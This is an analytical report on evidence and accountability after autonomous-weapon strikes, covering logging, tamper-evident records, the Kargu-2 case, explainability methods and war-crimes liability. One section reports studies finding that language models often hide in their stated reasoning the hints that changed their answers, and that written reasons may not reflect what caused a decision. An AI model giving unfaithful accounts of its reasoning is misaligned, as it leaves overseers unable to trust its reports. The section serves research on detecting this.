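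Video takes up most of the space in a log. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, is 6.2 megabytes. At 30 images a second, an hour of video comes to about 670 gigabytes uncompressed, or 3.6 gigabytes when compressed to 8 megabits a second. Ten one-kilobyte decision records a second from the munition would add only 36 megabytes an hour.

| Record | Data per hour | Data rate | Time to send one hour's data at 100 kbit/s |
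|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video | About 670 GB | 1.5 Gbit/s | About 1.7 years |
| Compressed video | 3.6 GB | 8 Mbit/s | 80 hours |
| Decision records | 36 MB | 80 kbit/s | 48 minutes |

A drone that returns to base could store all three. A munition that can save data only by sending it over a 100-kilobit-per-second link could transmit only the decision records as it flies. One kilobyte can hold the labels, positions and scores of about 50 detected objects, at 20 bytes each. With these records, an investigator could establish that the munition labelled something a launcher and attacked it, but would have no picture showing that it was a bus.

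Video compression discards fine detail that the recogniser may have used, so compressed video may not be good enough for replay, even though a person can usually still recognise a bus in it. Suppose the munition attacks anything that scores at least 0.80, and it gave the original image of the bus 0.81. If the compressed image scores 0.79, the replayed software will not attack the bus, and an investigator might wrongly suspect that someone had changed the model. One solution is to compress each image in flight and give the recogniser the compressed version. The recording then matches the recogniser's input exactly, but the extra processing takes time and the recogniser may become less accurate.

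Another solution is to save a small part of the image uncompressed. A patch of 200 by 200 pixels around the target takes up 120 kilobytes. The decision records use 80 of the link's 100 kilobits a second, so sending the patch would take 48 seconds, or just under 10 if the munition paused the records. An investigator could then see what the munition attacked, but would still need the rest of the image for a full replay.

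A recoverable weapon can save space by continually overwriting its oldest video and keeping only the last 30 seconds before each engagement, which would take 5.6 gigabytes. That footage would miss any earlier cause, such as an error in the munition's estimate of its position ten minutes before the strike.

Logging also competes with the weapon's other tasks. *Fast or Accurate?* points out that recording uses computing resources and that heavy logging could make a vehicle less efficient. The paper questions whether makers of fast, safety-critical systems can guarantee logs that capture every detail of a failure, and calls for logging standards to be in place before accidents happen. Testers would have to run trials with logging on, because it might change which images the weapon has time to process.

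### When the record is destroyed or its times are wrong

Most loitering munitions destroy their own memory when they hit something, but much of the log can survive if the launcher keeps it. The launcher already has the software version, the mission settings and the operator's commands from before take-off, so it can store them without a radio link. Records of what happens after take-off have to come from the munition's transmissions, a recorder that survives the explosion, or another aircraft watching the strike.

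Jamming can cut off the transmissions just as the munition chooses a target. A reusable drone could store its records until the link returns, but a munition may explode first. The munition could send copies to nearby drones, though these may face the same jamming and may not return either. For a munition designed to attack without a radio link, like Russia's V2U, investigators may have only the launch records and whatever they find at the site. An army can foresee this gap before it uses such a weapon.

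*Towards Improving Validation, Verification, Crash Investigations, and Event Reconstruction of Flight-Critical Systems* (2009) sets out requirements for forensic logging on aircraft. The system should write each piece of evidence completely or not at all, so that a sudden loss of power cannot leave a partial entry. Engineers should also be able to adjust the level of detail to avoid filling the downlink or draining the power supply. A munition, for example, could send brief records while searching and more detailed ones once it selects a target.

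Even complete logs can show the wrong sequence of events if their clocks disagree. Suppose the operator's console records an order to abort at 14:05:10, and the munition's log records that it selected the bus at 14:05:08. The operator appears to have acted two seconds too late. But if the munition's clock was five seconds behind the console's, it selected the bus at 14:05:13, three seconds after the order. Investigators would then want to know whether the order reached the munition and, if so, why it had no effect.

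Clocks drift only slightly during a short flight. A clock with an error of 20 parts per million would gain or lose about 0.07 seconds an hour. A larger error is more likely to come from setting the clock wrongly before launch or correcting it with a false satellite signal. Engineers can make clock errors easier to detect by numbering each message and recording when it left one device and reached the other, because a message can't arrive before it leaves.

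### Tampering, custody and capture

The state that used the weapon will usually hold the log and may have reasons to alter it. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to detect changes without making the state hand over its military data. Their method was meant to prove that a person had ordered each attack with a remotely controlled weapon. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that wanted to ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

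Under their proposal, the state would keep a record of the moments up to and including each engagement command. The record could include the images on the operator's screen, video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes from physical keys assigned to the operator and commander. A separate device, called a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to inspection, would calculate a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that no longer matches the record if anyone changes even one bit of it. The glass box would store the hash with the time of the command, and inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes periodically.

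If someone later questioned an attack, the state could show the relevant record to investigators, who could check it against the hash. Until then, the organisation would hold only the hash, a meaningless string of characters. A second glass box, on the weapon, would detect when it fired and store the code sent from the console. If the weapon had fired without a matching code, or before the command, investigators would have reason to suspect that no person had ordered the attack.

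The same technique would work for lawful autonomous weapons if the glass box sealed the launch settings and each of the munition's own decisions. A typical hash is 32 bytes, small enough to send over almost any link. But a hash helps only if the full record also survives, because it can't restore video that burned with the munition. A hash also can't show that a record was true when it was sealed. If the munition relied on a false position signal, the log would preserve the false position.

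Engineers can make deletions detectable by including the hash of each log entry in the next one. Removing an entry from the middle then breaks the chain of hashes. Someone could still cut entries off the end undetected, unless the munition had already sent its latest hash elsewhere.

Investigators also need to know who has handled the original record. After the Vincennes shootdown, a courier took the ship's tapes to a naval laboratory, which signed a receipt for them and copied them, losing less than 1% of one non-critical tape. This chain of custody made it harder to swap or change the tapes unnoticed. But the US Navy held them throughout, so an outside body with its own copy of the hashes would have given the public more assurance.

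An enemy who captures an unexploded munition might read its log and learn where it came from, how it searches and which objects it is built to attack. To keep a captor from reading the log, the munition can encrypt its records with a key that cannot decrypt them, while the decryption key stays at headquarters. The captor could still examine the munition's working software, which has to be readable for the munition to run, so encrypting the log does not protect the target profile.

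### Recorders on aircraft, cars and robots

Airliners have the most mature recording system, and proposals for robots often copy it. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) recommended that every autonomous robot keep a log like a flight data recorder's and have a registered legal custodian. US rules require newer large airliners to record at least 88 kinds of measurement, including control positions and engine settings, and to keep at least the last 25 hours of data. Modern recorders can survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and carry a beacon that helps searchers find them underwater.

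Few of these features transfer easily to a small munition. A crash-proof recorder typically weighs several kilograms, and a beacon could lead the enemy to it. Flight recorders also store mostly measurements and control inputs, from which engineers can reconstruct what a conventional aircraft did. They would also need a recogniser's images and model to replay its decision. A recorder is useful only to people who can obtain it. In the Vincennes inquiry, American investigators did not have the airliner's black box, which they thought Iran was best placed to provide.

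Recorders in automated cars can be much simpler. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to record events such as the system switching on or off, prompting the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can work out from this short list whether the driver or the system was in control, but they need much more data to explain why the system failed to detect a pedestrian. McKendrick (2022), in *Time for Black-Box Recorders in Vehicles and Robots?*, reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board was pressing manufacturers to fit automated vehicles with standardised black boxes.

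In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could work out why the robot acted as it did. This would suit a weapon with a trained recogniser better than a flight recorder would. But it does not by itself solve the problem that a munition destroys its recorder when it explodes.

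IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard for autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency instead of prescribing one device. It sets out separate levels, from zero to five, for different groups, including users, accident investigators and expert witnesses in court. A military buyer could use a contract to require a high level for investigators while keeping the records secret from everyone else. The buyer would still have to specify which records must survive if the communications link fails.

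### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A very small log could have settled one of the best-known disputes about autonomous weapons. In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government drove fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) described how drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the retreating forces. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that attacks by diving into its target, either under an operator's control or by steering itself with image recognition. The report said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

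The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report does not say for certain that these systems killed anyone, although many news outlets took it as describing the first case of autonomous weapons hunting people. A munition that can attack without a link to an operator may still have had one that day, with the operator choosing the target. The fighters were also under attack from crewed artillery and ordinary drones, so casualties among them do not show that a Kargu-2 hit anyone.

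Experts read the same passage differently. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reproduces The Verge's reporting on the dispute. Zak Kallenborn, a drone and terrorism researcher, thought the Panel's report "heavily implies" that machine learning selected targets in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. The manufacturer's claims about onboard machine learning did not settle the question, because they concerned what the drone could do.

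Turkey denied that it had happened. Ismail Demir, the head of its defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish system has a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. TurDef added that the allegations came from people whose names were confidential. Demir described how Turkish forces are meant to operate, which is not evidence of what a Libyan force did with a particular drone.

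Witnesses could not have settled the matter either. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that an autonomous drone looks just like one under remote control. Even taking a weapon apart would not always reveal what it can do. If investigators found that a Kargu-2 could select its own targets, that could be enough to classify the weapon on the GGE Chair's later reading, but it would not establish who or what selected a target in the March 2020 attack.

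For that, investigators would need the drone's operating mode at launch, any commands it received and a record of when it selected its target. These would take a few kilobytes, far less than the Vincennes recorded on tape. If they show that the drone was in automatic mode and selected its target after its last contact with the operator, the operator could not have chosen that target. Determining whether the target was lawful would also require images and evidence from the ground.

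In July 2026, a drone struck near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Because the drone missed, investigators cannot confirm from the point of impact alone that its software had selected the station's propane tanks. Unless they can recover a record of the object the software selected, they may be unable to tell whether it identified the target correctly and the drone then missed, or whether it misidentified the target.

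## Can an investigator find out why the system chose a target?

If the records survive, investigators can often establish which object a weapon selected. Finding out why is harder, partly because people who ask why may want different kinds of explanation.

Imagine a loitering munition sent to find rocket launchers strikes a plumber's truck on a dirt track, killing the driver. The truck was carrying a long pipe on its roof. The log is complete and shows that the recogniser scored the truck 0.90 as a rocket launcher, above the attack threshold of 0.75.

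An engineer may want to know which inputs and settings caused the 0.90 and how much each contributed. The engineer will also want to know what the recogniser has generally learned to respond to, because if it responds to any long tube on a vehicle, the same thing will happen again. A lawyer wants reasons that justify treating the truck as a military objective and accepting the expected harm, and that can be judged against the rules on attacks.

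An investigator can get evidence of the causal chain and the general tendency from a neural network, but not the justification. The network computes a score from pixels, and no step in that calculation is a judgement that a vehicle is a lawful target or that a death is proportionate. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that explanation methods in general identify the features that influenced a prediction, but don't show whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. An attack can also be unlawful even when the recogniser identifies the target correctly, as with the radar beside the apartment block.

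If weapons eventually explain their decisions in legal terms, as some people hope, someone will still have to check whether the explanations are true, because they will be outputs of the system too. In 2018, for example, Salmanowitz imagined a system reporting that it had not engaged a target because too many civilians were nearby. The duties under IHL would still fall on people, so they would have to adopt such reasons as their own and defend them.

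Investigators still need the causal chain and the general tendency. Just Security notes that they have to work out whether harm came from malice, a technical glitch or a systemic problem. A damaged camera would point to a glitch, while a recogniser that gives every truck with a pipe a score above 0.75 would point to a systemic problem in training or testing.

### Four ways to examine the strike on the truck

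A saliency map is a heat map showing how sensitive the score was to each part of an image. In the simplest version, the investigator runs the recogniser on the recorded image and calculates how much a very small change to each pixel would change the score. If *F(x)* is the score for image *x*, the map is |∂*F(x)*/∂*x*|, the size of the score's gradient at each pixel. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal feature maps, which record where in the image the network has detected various patterns. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values.

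If the saliency map is brightest along the pipe, small changes there would have altered the score. Removing the pipe is a large change, so the map doesn't establish that the truck would have escaped attack without it. The map also doesn't show whether the pipe's length, angle or shadow mattered. It can also be dark over something important. If the pipe is so distinct that slightly altering its pixels doesn't change the score, the gradient there may be close to zero.

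A local surrogate is a simple formula that imitates the network for images close to the one in question. LIME, which Hase and Bansal tested on text and tables, can also build one for images. The investigator divides the picture into patches, makes hundreds of copies with different patches hidden, and runs the network on all of them. A program then fits a formula in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. For the truck, the patches showing the pipe and the dirt track might have the largest amounts.

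The investigator can also replay the decision with one feature changed, for example by editing the pipe out of the image or replacing the track with tarmac. Suppose the replays give these scores:

| | Dirt track | Tarmac |
|---|---|---|
| With the pipe | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Without the pipe | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Removing either the pipe or the track would have brought the score below 0.75, so the strike depended on both. A surrogate could obscure this. If it weighted all four versions equally, it would assign 0.20 to the track and 0.30 to the pipe, the average of the 0.50 the pipe adds on the track and the 0.10 it adds on tarmac. SHAP, another common method, averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features and would give the same figures here. These two numbers alone do not show that the pipe has little effect on tarmac, or that the track has none without the pipe.

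These results would suggest checking whether the recogniser learned from photographs that mostly showed launchers on dirt tracks, since Shaya's radar network had partly learned to recognise the ground. But if the software that removes the pipe leaves a smear on the roof, the score may fall because of the smear rather than the missing pipe. A better check would be to photograph a similar truck at the site, with and without a pipe, from the angle of the munition's camera.

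Investigators can also inspect the network's internal representations, the patterns of activity it produces as it processes an image. They would run it on many pictures of vehicles with and without long tubes and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two groups. If the same pattern appeared when the network processed the recorded image of the truck, they would suppress it during a replay and see whether the score fell. They need this last step because a network can represent something without using it in the decision.

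This could show that the recogniser responds to tubes in general and that this response contributed to the strike. But "tube" would be the investigators' own name for the pattern, which might also respond to ladders, gutters and planks. To find out, they would have to run the recogniser on vehicles carrying those things. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a study of explainable AI in the military, describes an image classifier whose good performance was misleading because it recognised horses from copyright tags that happened to appear on the horse pictures it had learned from.

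Designers could avoid some of this work by using explicit, readable rules, but Mohan notes that such simple systems are usually less capable. Most methods therefore construct an explanation of a complex model afterwards. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls this "post-hoc rationalisation" and warns that people can generally find where the explanation departs from the real decision process only by probing the model.

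### How far to trust a heat map

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the output. A heat map centred on the pipe looks convincing because a person would also look at the pipe, but that is not evidence that the map is faithful.

Researchers began to test this systematically in the late 2010s. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled models' parameters, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, and found that some saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps can't be showing what the model learned. Sara Hooker and colleagues later removed the features that each method ranked most important and retrained the models. Several methods identified important features little better than a random ranking did.

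Tests of whether saliency maps are faithful can mislead. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency methods on a network that classifies breast scans. They removed parts of each scan in the order that a method ranked them and used the area under the confidence curve to measure how quickly the network's confidence fell. A smaller area means a more faithful map.

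When the researchers painted the removed parts black, a random order scored 0.355 and the best method scored 0.346, almost the same. When they made the network ignore those parts instead, a random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. The researchers think the black patches looked so unlike a real scan that they disrupted the network wherever they were placed. Investigators who painted out the truck's pipe with a black bar would risk the same error.

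Most of the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in scans with a malignant tumour, but their faithfulness scores differed considerably, so a plausible map can be a poor explanation. This finding matters more for investigators than the study's ranking of the methods, which may not hold elsewhere because the network classified only 57% of test scans correctly and the study covered a single task.

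A broader benchmark suggests that armies can't pick one good explanation method and use it for every weapon. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight vision models. Some were convolutional networks, which build up their results from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and others were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

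Grad-CAM and related methods scored best on most models when tested on whether the heat map pointed inside a box drawn around the object. A stricter, pixel-by-pixel test showed that they had scored well largely because the box test was easy. Another method gave very stable maps that located objects poorly. An army that wants to use heat maps in investigations should therefore test them on the exact recogniser in the weapon, preferably before an incident occurs.

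Different methods may also give different explanations of the same decision. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that explanations often vary widely between methods and depend on the chosen settings. Malicious providers can also manipulate them. In the truck case, a map that highlights the pipe makes the mistake look understandable, while one that highlights the track suggests poor training data, so the army might prefer the first. It would be harder to select a convenient map if the army had to commit to a method and its settings before using the weapon.

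Günther and colleagues also proved a limit on what an explanation of a single decision can reveal. They start with all the functions that the model might be. Knowing the model's score for one input rules out every function that gives that input a different score. They call an explanation informative if the functions that remain after it are also less complex as a group, measured roughly by how well they could fit random data. For smooth functions in general, the gradient at one point is not informative, because a function with the right gradient there could still have almost any values elsewhere. It becomes informative if people also know that the function changes slowly, or that the explanation holds for all nearby inputs.

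The proof assumes tabular data, but its reasoning is also relevant to images. The problem is serious for a victim's lawyer who receives only one heat map from the army. It is much smaller for investigators who have the model, because they can run it on thousands of altered images and learn how it behaves on images similar to the original. Outside investigators should therefore ask for the means to run replays themselves instead of accepting a finished explanation.

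### When a system states its reasons

A language model that can process images could generate written reasons before selecting a target. In the truck case, it might write that the image shows a launch tube and no civilians. These reasons may not describe what caused the decision, even though they look like the justification a lawyer wants.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often plant a hint, such as a suggested answer, in a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by another team in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found acknowledgment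 rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Newer models have replaced many of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best systems, but they show how much the reliability of stated reasons can differ between models. This reliability is also difficult to measure. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the texts that models wrote while working on a problem, but in only 28.6% of the answers they gave to the user. A weapon's log that kept only the final statement could therefore lose the most useful part of the record.

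Another test is to interfere with a model's reasoning, as Tamera Lanham and colleagues did in 2023 by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the answer often stayed the same, which suggests that the written steps had not determined it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that models can go on writing long after settling on an answer. A vision model probably doesn't need written reasoning to label a truck, so its explanation of the label deserves particular suspicion.

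Researchers are trying to check stated reasons against a model's internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the activity in each layer of a language model into words as it writes, and uses these translations to detect unfaithful reasoning. Such translations also need checking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* examines a method that describes a model's internal state in text and scores the text by how well another program can reconstruct the state from it. A description can identify the state well enough to pass that test without explaining how the model reached its answer.

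Investigators can test a system's stated reasons as they would a witness's claim. For example, a system may have written that it attacked a truck because of a launch tube, when the object was actually a pipe. Investigators can remove the pipe and run the system again. If it still selects the truck, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

### Wood's critique and the reply to it

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that explainable AI helps the people who design and troubleshoot military systems more than those who deploy them. An engineer who learns that a recogniser responds to dirt tracks can collect better training images. An operator about to launch a munition mostly needs to know where it is safe to use and how often it makes mistakes.

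His later work with others fits this view. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) say that weapons with narrow autonomy generally raise concerns about reliability, predictability and mistaken targeting. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that laboratory figures are not enough, because reliability also depends on who uses the weapon and in what context. People can assess all of this without explaining any single decision.

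Explanations are more useful to people who can still act on them. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) proposes heat maps as explanations for a system that only advises its users. In its example, a submarine's crew must confirm each step and can avoid attacking a fishing boat that the system might mistake for a military vessel. Operators cannot intervene this way after launching a munition that has no data link.

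Lawyers and campaigners reply that someone has to answer for the weapon afterwards. The Asser Institute's *Performance or Explainability?* (2024) summarises an argument by Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers that an error by an unexplainable system might count as unforeseeable, which would make it hard to hold anyone accountable. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* calls for a legal requirement of explicability, meaning that people can understand a system's inner workings. The requirement would rule out some designs, and the group thinks it would also help courts judge how people used the systems that were still allowed.

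Wood's argument is about deployment. An investigator's work is closer to troubleshooting, because the investigator is looking for a fault and has weeks instead of seconds to find it. Wood's view is therefore compatible with making systems easier to examine after an attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* itself acknowledges that the "reasoning" of swarms may be so alien to people that it complicates reviews of their missions.

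Trials can show how often a recogniser makes a mistake without showing why, so the claim about foreseeability is too strong if it means that people can foresee only errors they can explain. An explanation matters more when the trials missed the error. If investigators discover that the recogniser responds to any pipe on a dirt track, they can ask whether testing it on a few hundred pictures of ordinary work trucks would have revealed the problem.

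Requiring an explainable design could also lead to more deaths. Kwik and van Engers accept that simpler, more explainable models may perform worse. In the earlier example of an area with 980 civilian vehicles, a recogniser with a 2% error rate would wrongly flag about 20 of them, compared with about 10 at a 1% rate. Those extra mistakes would be hard to justify just because investigators could explain them better. Replays avoid this trade-off because they do not change the recogniser, but they still require good records.

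Courts may also not need a complete explanation of why the system chose a target. Sarah Logan, who studies international relations, argues in *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war* (2026) that courts can assign responsibility without absolute certainty. Her example is the use of new forms of evidence at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges relied on DNA analysis although they were not experts in it. They heard experts from both sides and compared the results with witness statements and other evidence.

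Logan writes about AI that advises governments on going to war, but a court could treat a replay of the truck strike in much the same way. An army's expert could present the four scores, and the other side's expert could repeat the test with better edits. The comparison with DNA is limited because DNA matching was already an established technique, while no method of explaining a weapon's decisions has a comparable record. Both experts would also need to have the model. The tribunal admitted American satellite images of suspected mass graves even though the United States would not allow discussion of how it had obtained them. If an army withheld its recogniser on similar grounds, nobody outside the army could challenge its replay.

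### What a soldier could tell the investigator

If a soldier had destroyed the truck with a missile, investigators would start by asking why. The soldier might say the pipe looked like a launch tube. This could be true, or the soldier could have unknowingly made up the reason afterwards. As Mohan points out, people can't justify all their actions either, and the crew of the Vincennes sincerely remembered an airliner descending when it was climbing.

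Investigators can test a network's response far more thoroughly than a soldier's. If a weapon fired on a plumber's truck carrying a pipe, they can run the scene through its network 10,000 times, with changes such as a shorter pipe or a different road, and earlier runs will not affect later ones. A soldier who knows that the driver was a plumber can never see the truck as it looked before the shot. A well-recorded weapon may therefore provide better evidence than a person of what led to the shot.

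The soldier can, however, explain what they believed about the truck and why they thought they were allowed to attack it. Investigators can question that account and compare it with radio messages and orders. Even if it is incomplete, it bears directly on whether the soldier acted reasonably. A score of 0.90 is not a belief, so investigators have to ask the people who approved the target profile and launched the munition what they believed and why they thought the attack was allowed. They might ask the commander, for example, whether plumbers or farmers were known to use the track, though such answers will have the usual faults of human testimony.

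International lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) objects to judging autonomous weapons by how far they differ from humans. He challenges the claim that these weapons could never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion. He also points out that soldiers make honest targeting mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible. On this view, if an army accepts "I thought it was a launcher" from a soldier, it would be unfair to demand a full explanation of a weapon's choice of target.

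Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody can make this comparison cleanly, because there are no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets and because errors by people and machines are often linked. The truck case shows such a link. The recogniser gave the wrong score, but people chose its training photographs, decided which vehicles to include in the trials and sent the munition to search a road that a plumber was using. A soldier's mistake might also have begun with someone else, such as an instructor who taught recruits to look for tubes.

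## When is an individual criminally responsible for an unlawful engagement?

War crimes have a mental element, called mens rea, so prosecutors must prove what a particular person intended, knew or, under some rules, chose to risk. An investigator can therefore find out exactly why a weapon hit a bus without showing that anyone committed a crime. When Bo wrote in May 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system, so lawyers have to reason from older cases.

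### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge by default. As Greipl (2023) explains in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, a person intends a consequence such as a death if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". For example, someone who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo may not want the passengers to die, but knows that they will.

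ICC judges at first interpreted this broadly. In 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, they accepted dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees that a crime may result and reconciles themselves to it. In 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, other judges rejected this and required "virtual certainty", meaning that it must be almost impossible for the accused to imagine that the consequence will not occur. The court's appeals judges endorsed this standard in 2014, and it remains the leading view there.

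The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied a wider standard. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach, one of the most serious violations, to attack civilians "wilfully" and thereby cause death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol counts recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification, as wilful. The tribunal agreed when it tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It did not consider it enough for a person to be merely negligent by failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. National courts also try war crimes, and their definitions vary.

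The crimes themselves don't match the most likely violations very well. Bo (2022) argues in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that errors by autonomous weapons are more likely to break the rule against indiscriminate attacks than the rule against targeting civilians. Neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute contains a crime that fully corresponds to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Both the ICTY and the ICC have treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, but someone who fires without distinguishing between targets is usually risking hitting civilians rather than wanting to hit them.

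A mistake of fact excludes guilt under the Rome Statute if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A soldier who fires at a bus, honestly believing it is a missile launcher, does not intend to attack civilians. An operator of an autonomous weapon may never see the bus, and is usually mistaken instead about what the weapon will attack.

### What people knew at the time

Courts judge a decision on the information that the person had, or could reasonably have obtained, when making it. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark as they retreated from Soviet forces. The judges acquitted him on that charge, though not on others, because he could honestly have concluded at the time that the destruction was necessary. They thought that the facts, seen in hindsight, could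 well support the opposite conclusion, but they did not decide whether it had been necessary.

A complete record of what an autonomous weapon did is only part of the evidence needed to decide whether an individual is criminally responsible. Suppose a replay shows that the weapon struck a bus because its recogniser mistook a row of roof vents for a launch tube. If nobody had discovered this fault before the launch, the replay explains the strike but does not show that the operator knew about the fault. A test report warning about buses could show knowledge, but only if it existed before the launch and had reached the operator. If the operator could have read the report but did not, it is evidence of carelessness instead.

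Investigators need to preserve what was on the operator's screen, the instructions in force that day, and records of who opened which documents and when. In the Vincennes case, someone who saw only the computer data might wrongly conclude that the captain knew the airliner was climbing.

### One bus and four states of mind

Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition that has no data link to search a road for missile launchers. Twenty minutes later, it classifies a civilian bus as a launcher with a score of 0.83 and attacks, killing 12 passengers. Bo uses a similar example, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks hits a bus full of civilians. Whether the operator is guilty of a war crime could depend on what they were thinking, but the munition's log would be the same in either case.

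| Operator's state of mind | Likely result at the ICC | Likely result under the ICTY's standard | Record that would help to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that it would hit a bus | Guilty | Guilty | Footage of earlier strikes on buses that the operator had watched, and the traffic information for this road |
| Accepted a substantial risk | Not guilty | Guilty | A warning about buses, with proof that the operator had read it |
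| Failed to check | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless the operator suspected a problem | The warning, with access records showing that the operator never opened it |
| Could not have known | Not guilty | Not guilty | Test results and instructions from before the launch that gave no hint of the fault |

**The operator knew.** Suppose the operator had watched the same software attack every bus it met on three earlier missions, and knew that buses were the only large vehicles on this road. The operator might have hoped a launcher would appear, but was virtually certain that the munition would hit a bus. Bo considers virtual certainty sufficient under both standards. A defence lawyer at the ICC could cite a 2008 decision in the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader. Bo cites that decision as requiring direct intent for this kind of crime, which would mean the operator was criminally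 responsible only if they wanted to hit civilians.

An operator who did want to kill the passengers could argue instead that the munition was too unpredictable for anyone to know it would hit them. This defence fails on the usual reading of Article 30, under which a poor marksman who shoots at someone intends to kill even if a hit is unlikely. But some scholars think the article also requires awareness that the death will occur. Greipl warns that the unpredictability of learning systems may make this awareness harder to prove, even when someone deliberately uses them to commit a crime.

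**The operator accepted a substantial risk.** In the earlier example of an area with 980 civilian vehicles, about 34% of the vehicles flagged were civilian. An operator who knew this and launched anyway would be far from certain of hitting a civilian vehicle, but a court applying the ICTY's standard could well find the launch reckless.

The number of launches might also matter. If each strike independently has a 34% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, three strikes have a 71% chance of hitting at least one, and ten have a 98% chance. A prosecutor might argue that an operator who launched ten munitions was virtually certain to hit civilians, although this was not true of any single launch. The court would have to decide whether to assess the launches together.

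**The operator failed to check.** If the warning about buses was on page 40 of a manual that the operator never opened, the operator was probably negligent. The army could impose discipline, and national law might provide for a lesser offence. But if a colleague had mentioned trouble with buses and the operator replied that they would rather not know the details, a court could infer that the operator had recognised the risk. That reply would be much stronger evidence of recognition than the unopened manual.

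**The operator could not have known.** Suppose trials on thousands of vehicles had revealed no problem with buses, and soldiers had closed the road to civilians, but a lost driver strayed onto it. The operator committed no crime. If the people involved took all feasible precautions, the engagement may not have been unlawful either. Heller compares such cases to one in which a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it is not criminally responsible unless they suspected that it might malfunction.

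### Failing to stop the strike

If the munition has a data link, the operator may see the bus on a screen before the strike. Bo examines whether failing to stop an attack can itself be a war crime. The definitions of war crimes describe actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack, but most national legal systems also punish people who fail to prevent a harm that they had a duty to prevent. Additional Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from failures to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on failures to act, and its drafters deleted a proposed one, so scholars disagree about whether the ICC could convict someone for failing to stop an attack.

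Neither treaty makes it a crime merely to neglect the duty to verify a target or suspend an attack. Even where the law punishes omissions, it does so only if the operator could have acted. If the bus appeared on the screen four seconds before impact and an abort order took three seconds to reach the munition, the operator had one second to recognise the bus and send the order. Investigators could establish this only if they had accurate times for both the display and the link.

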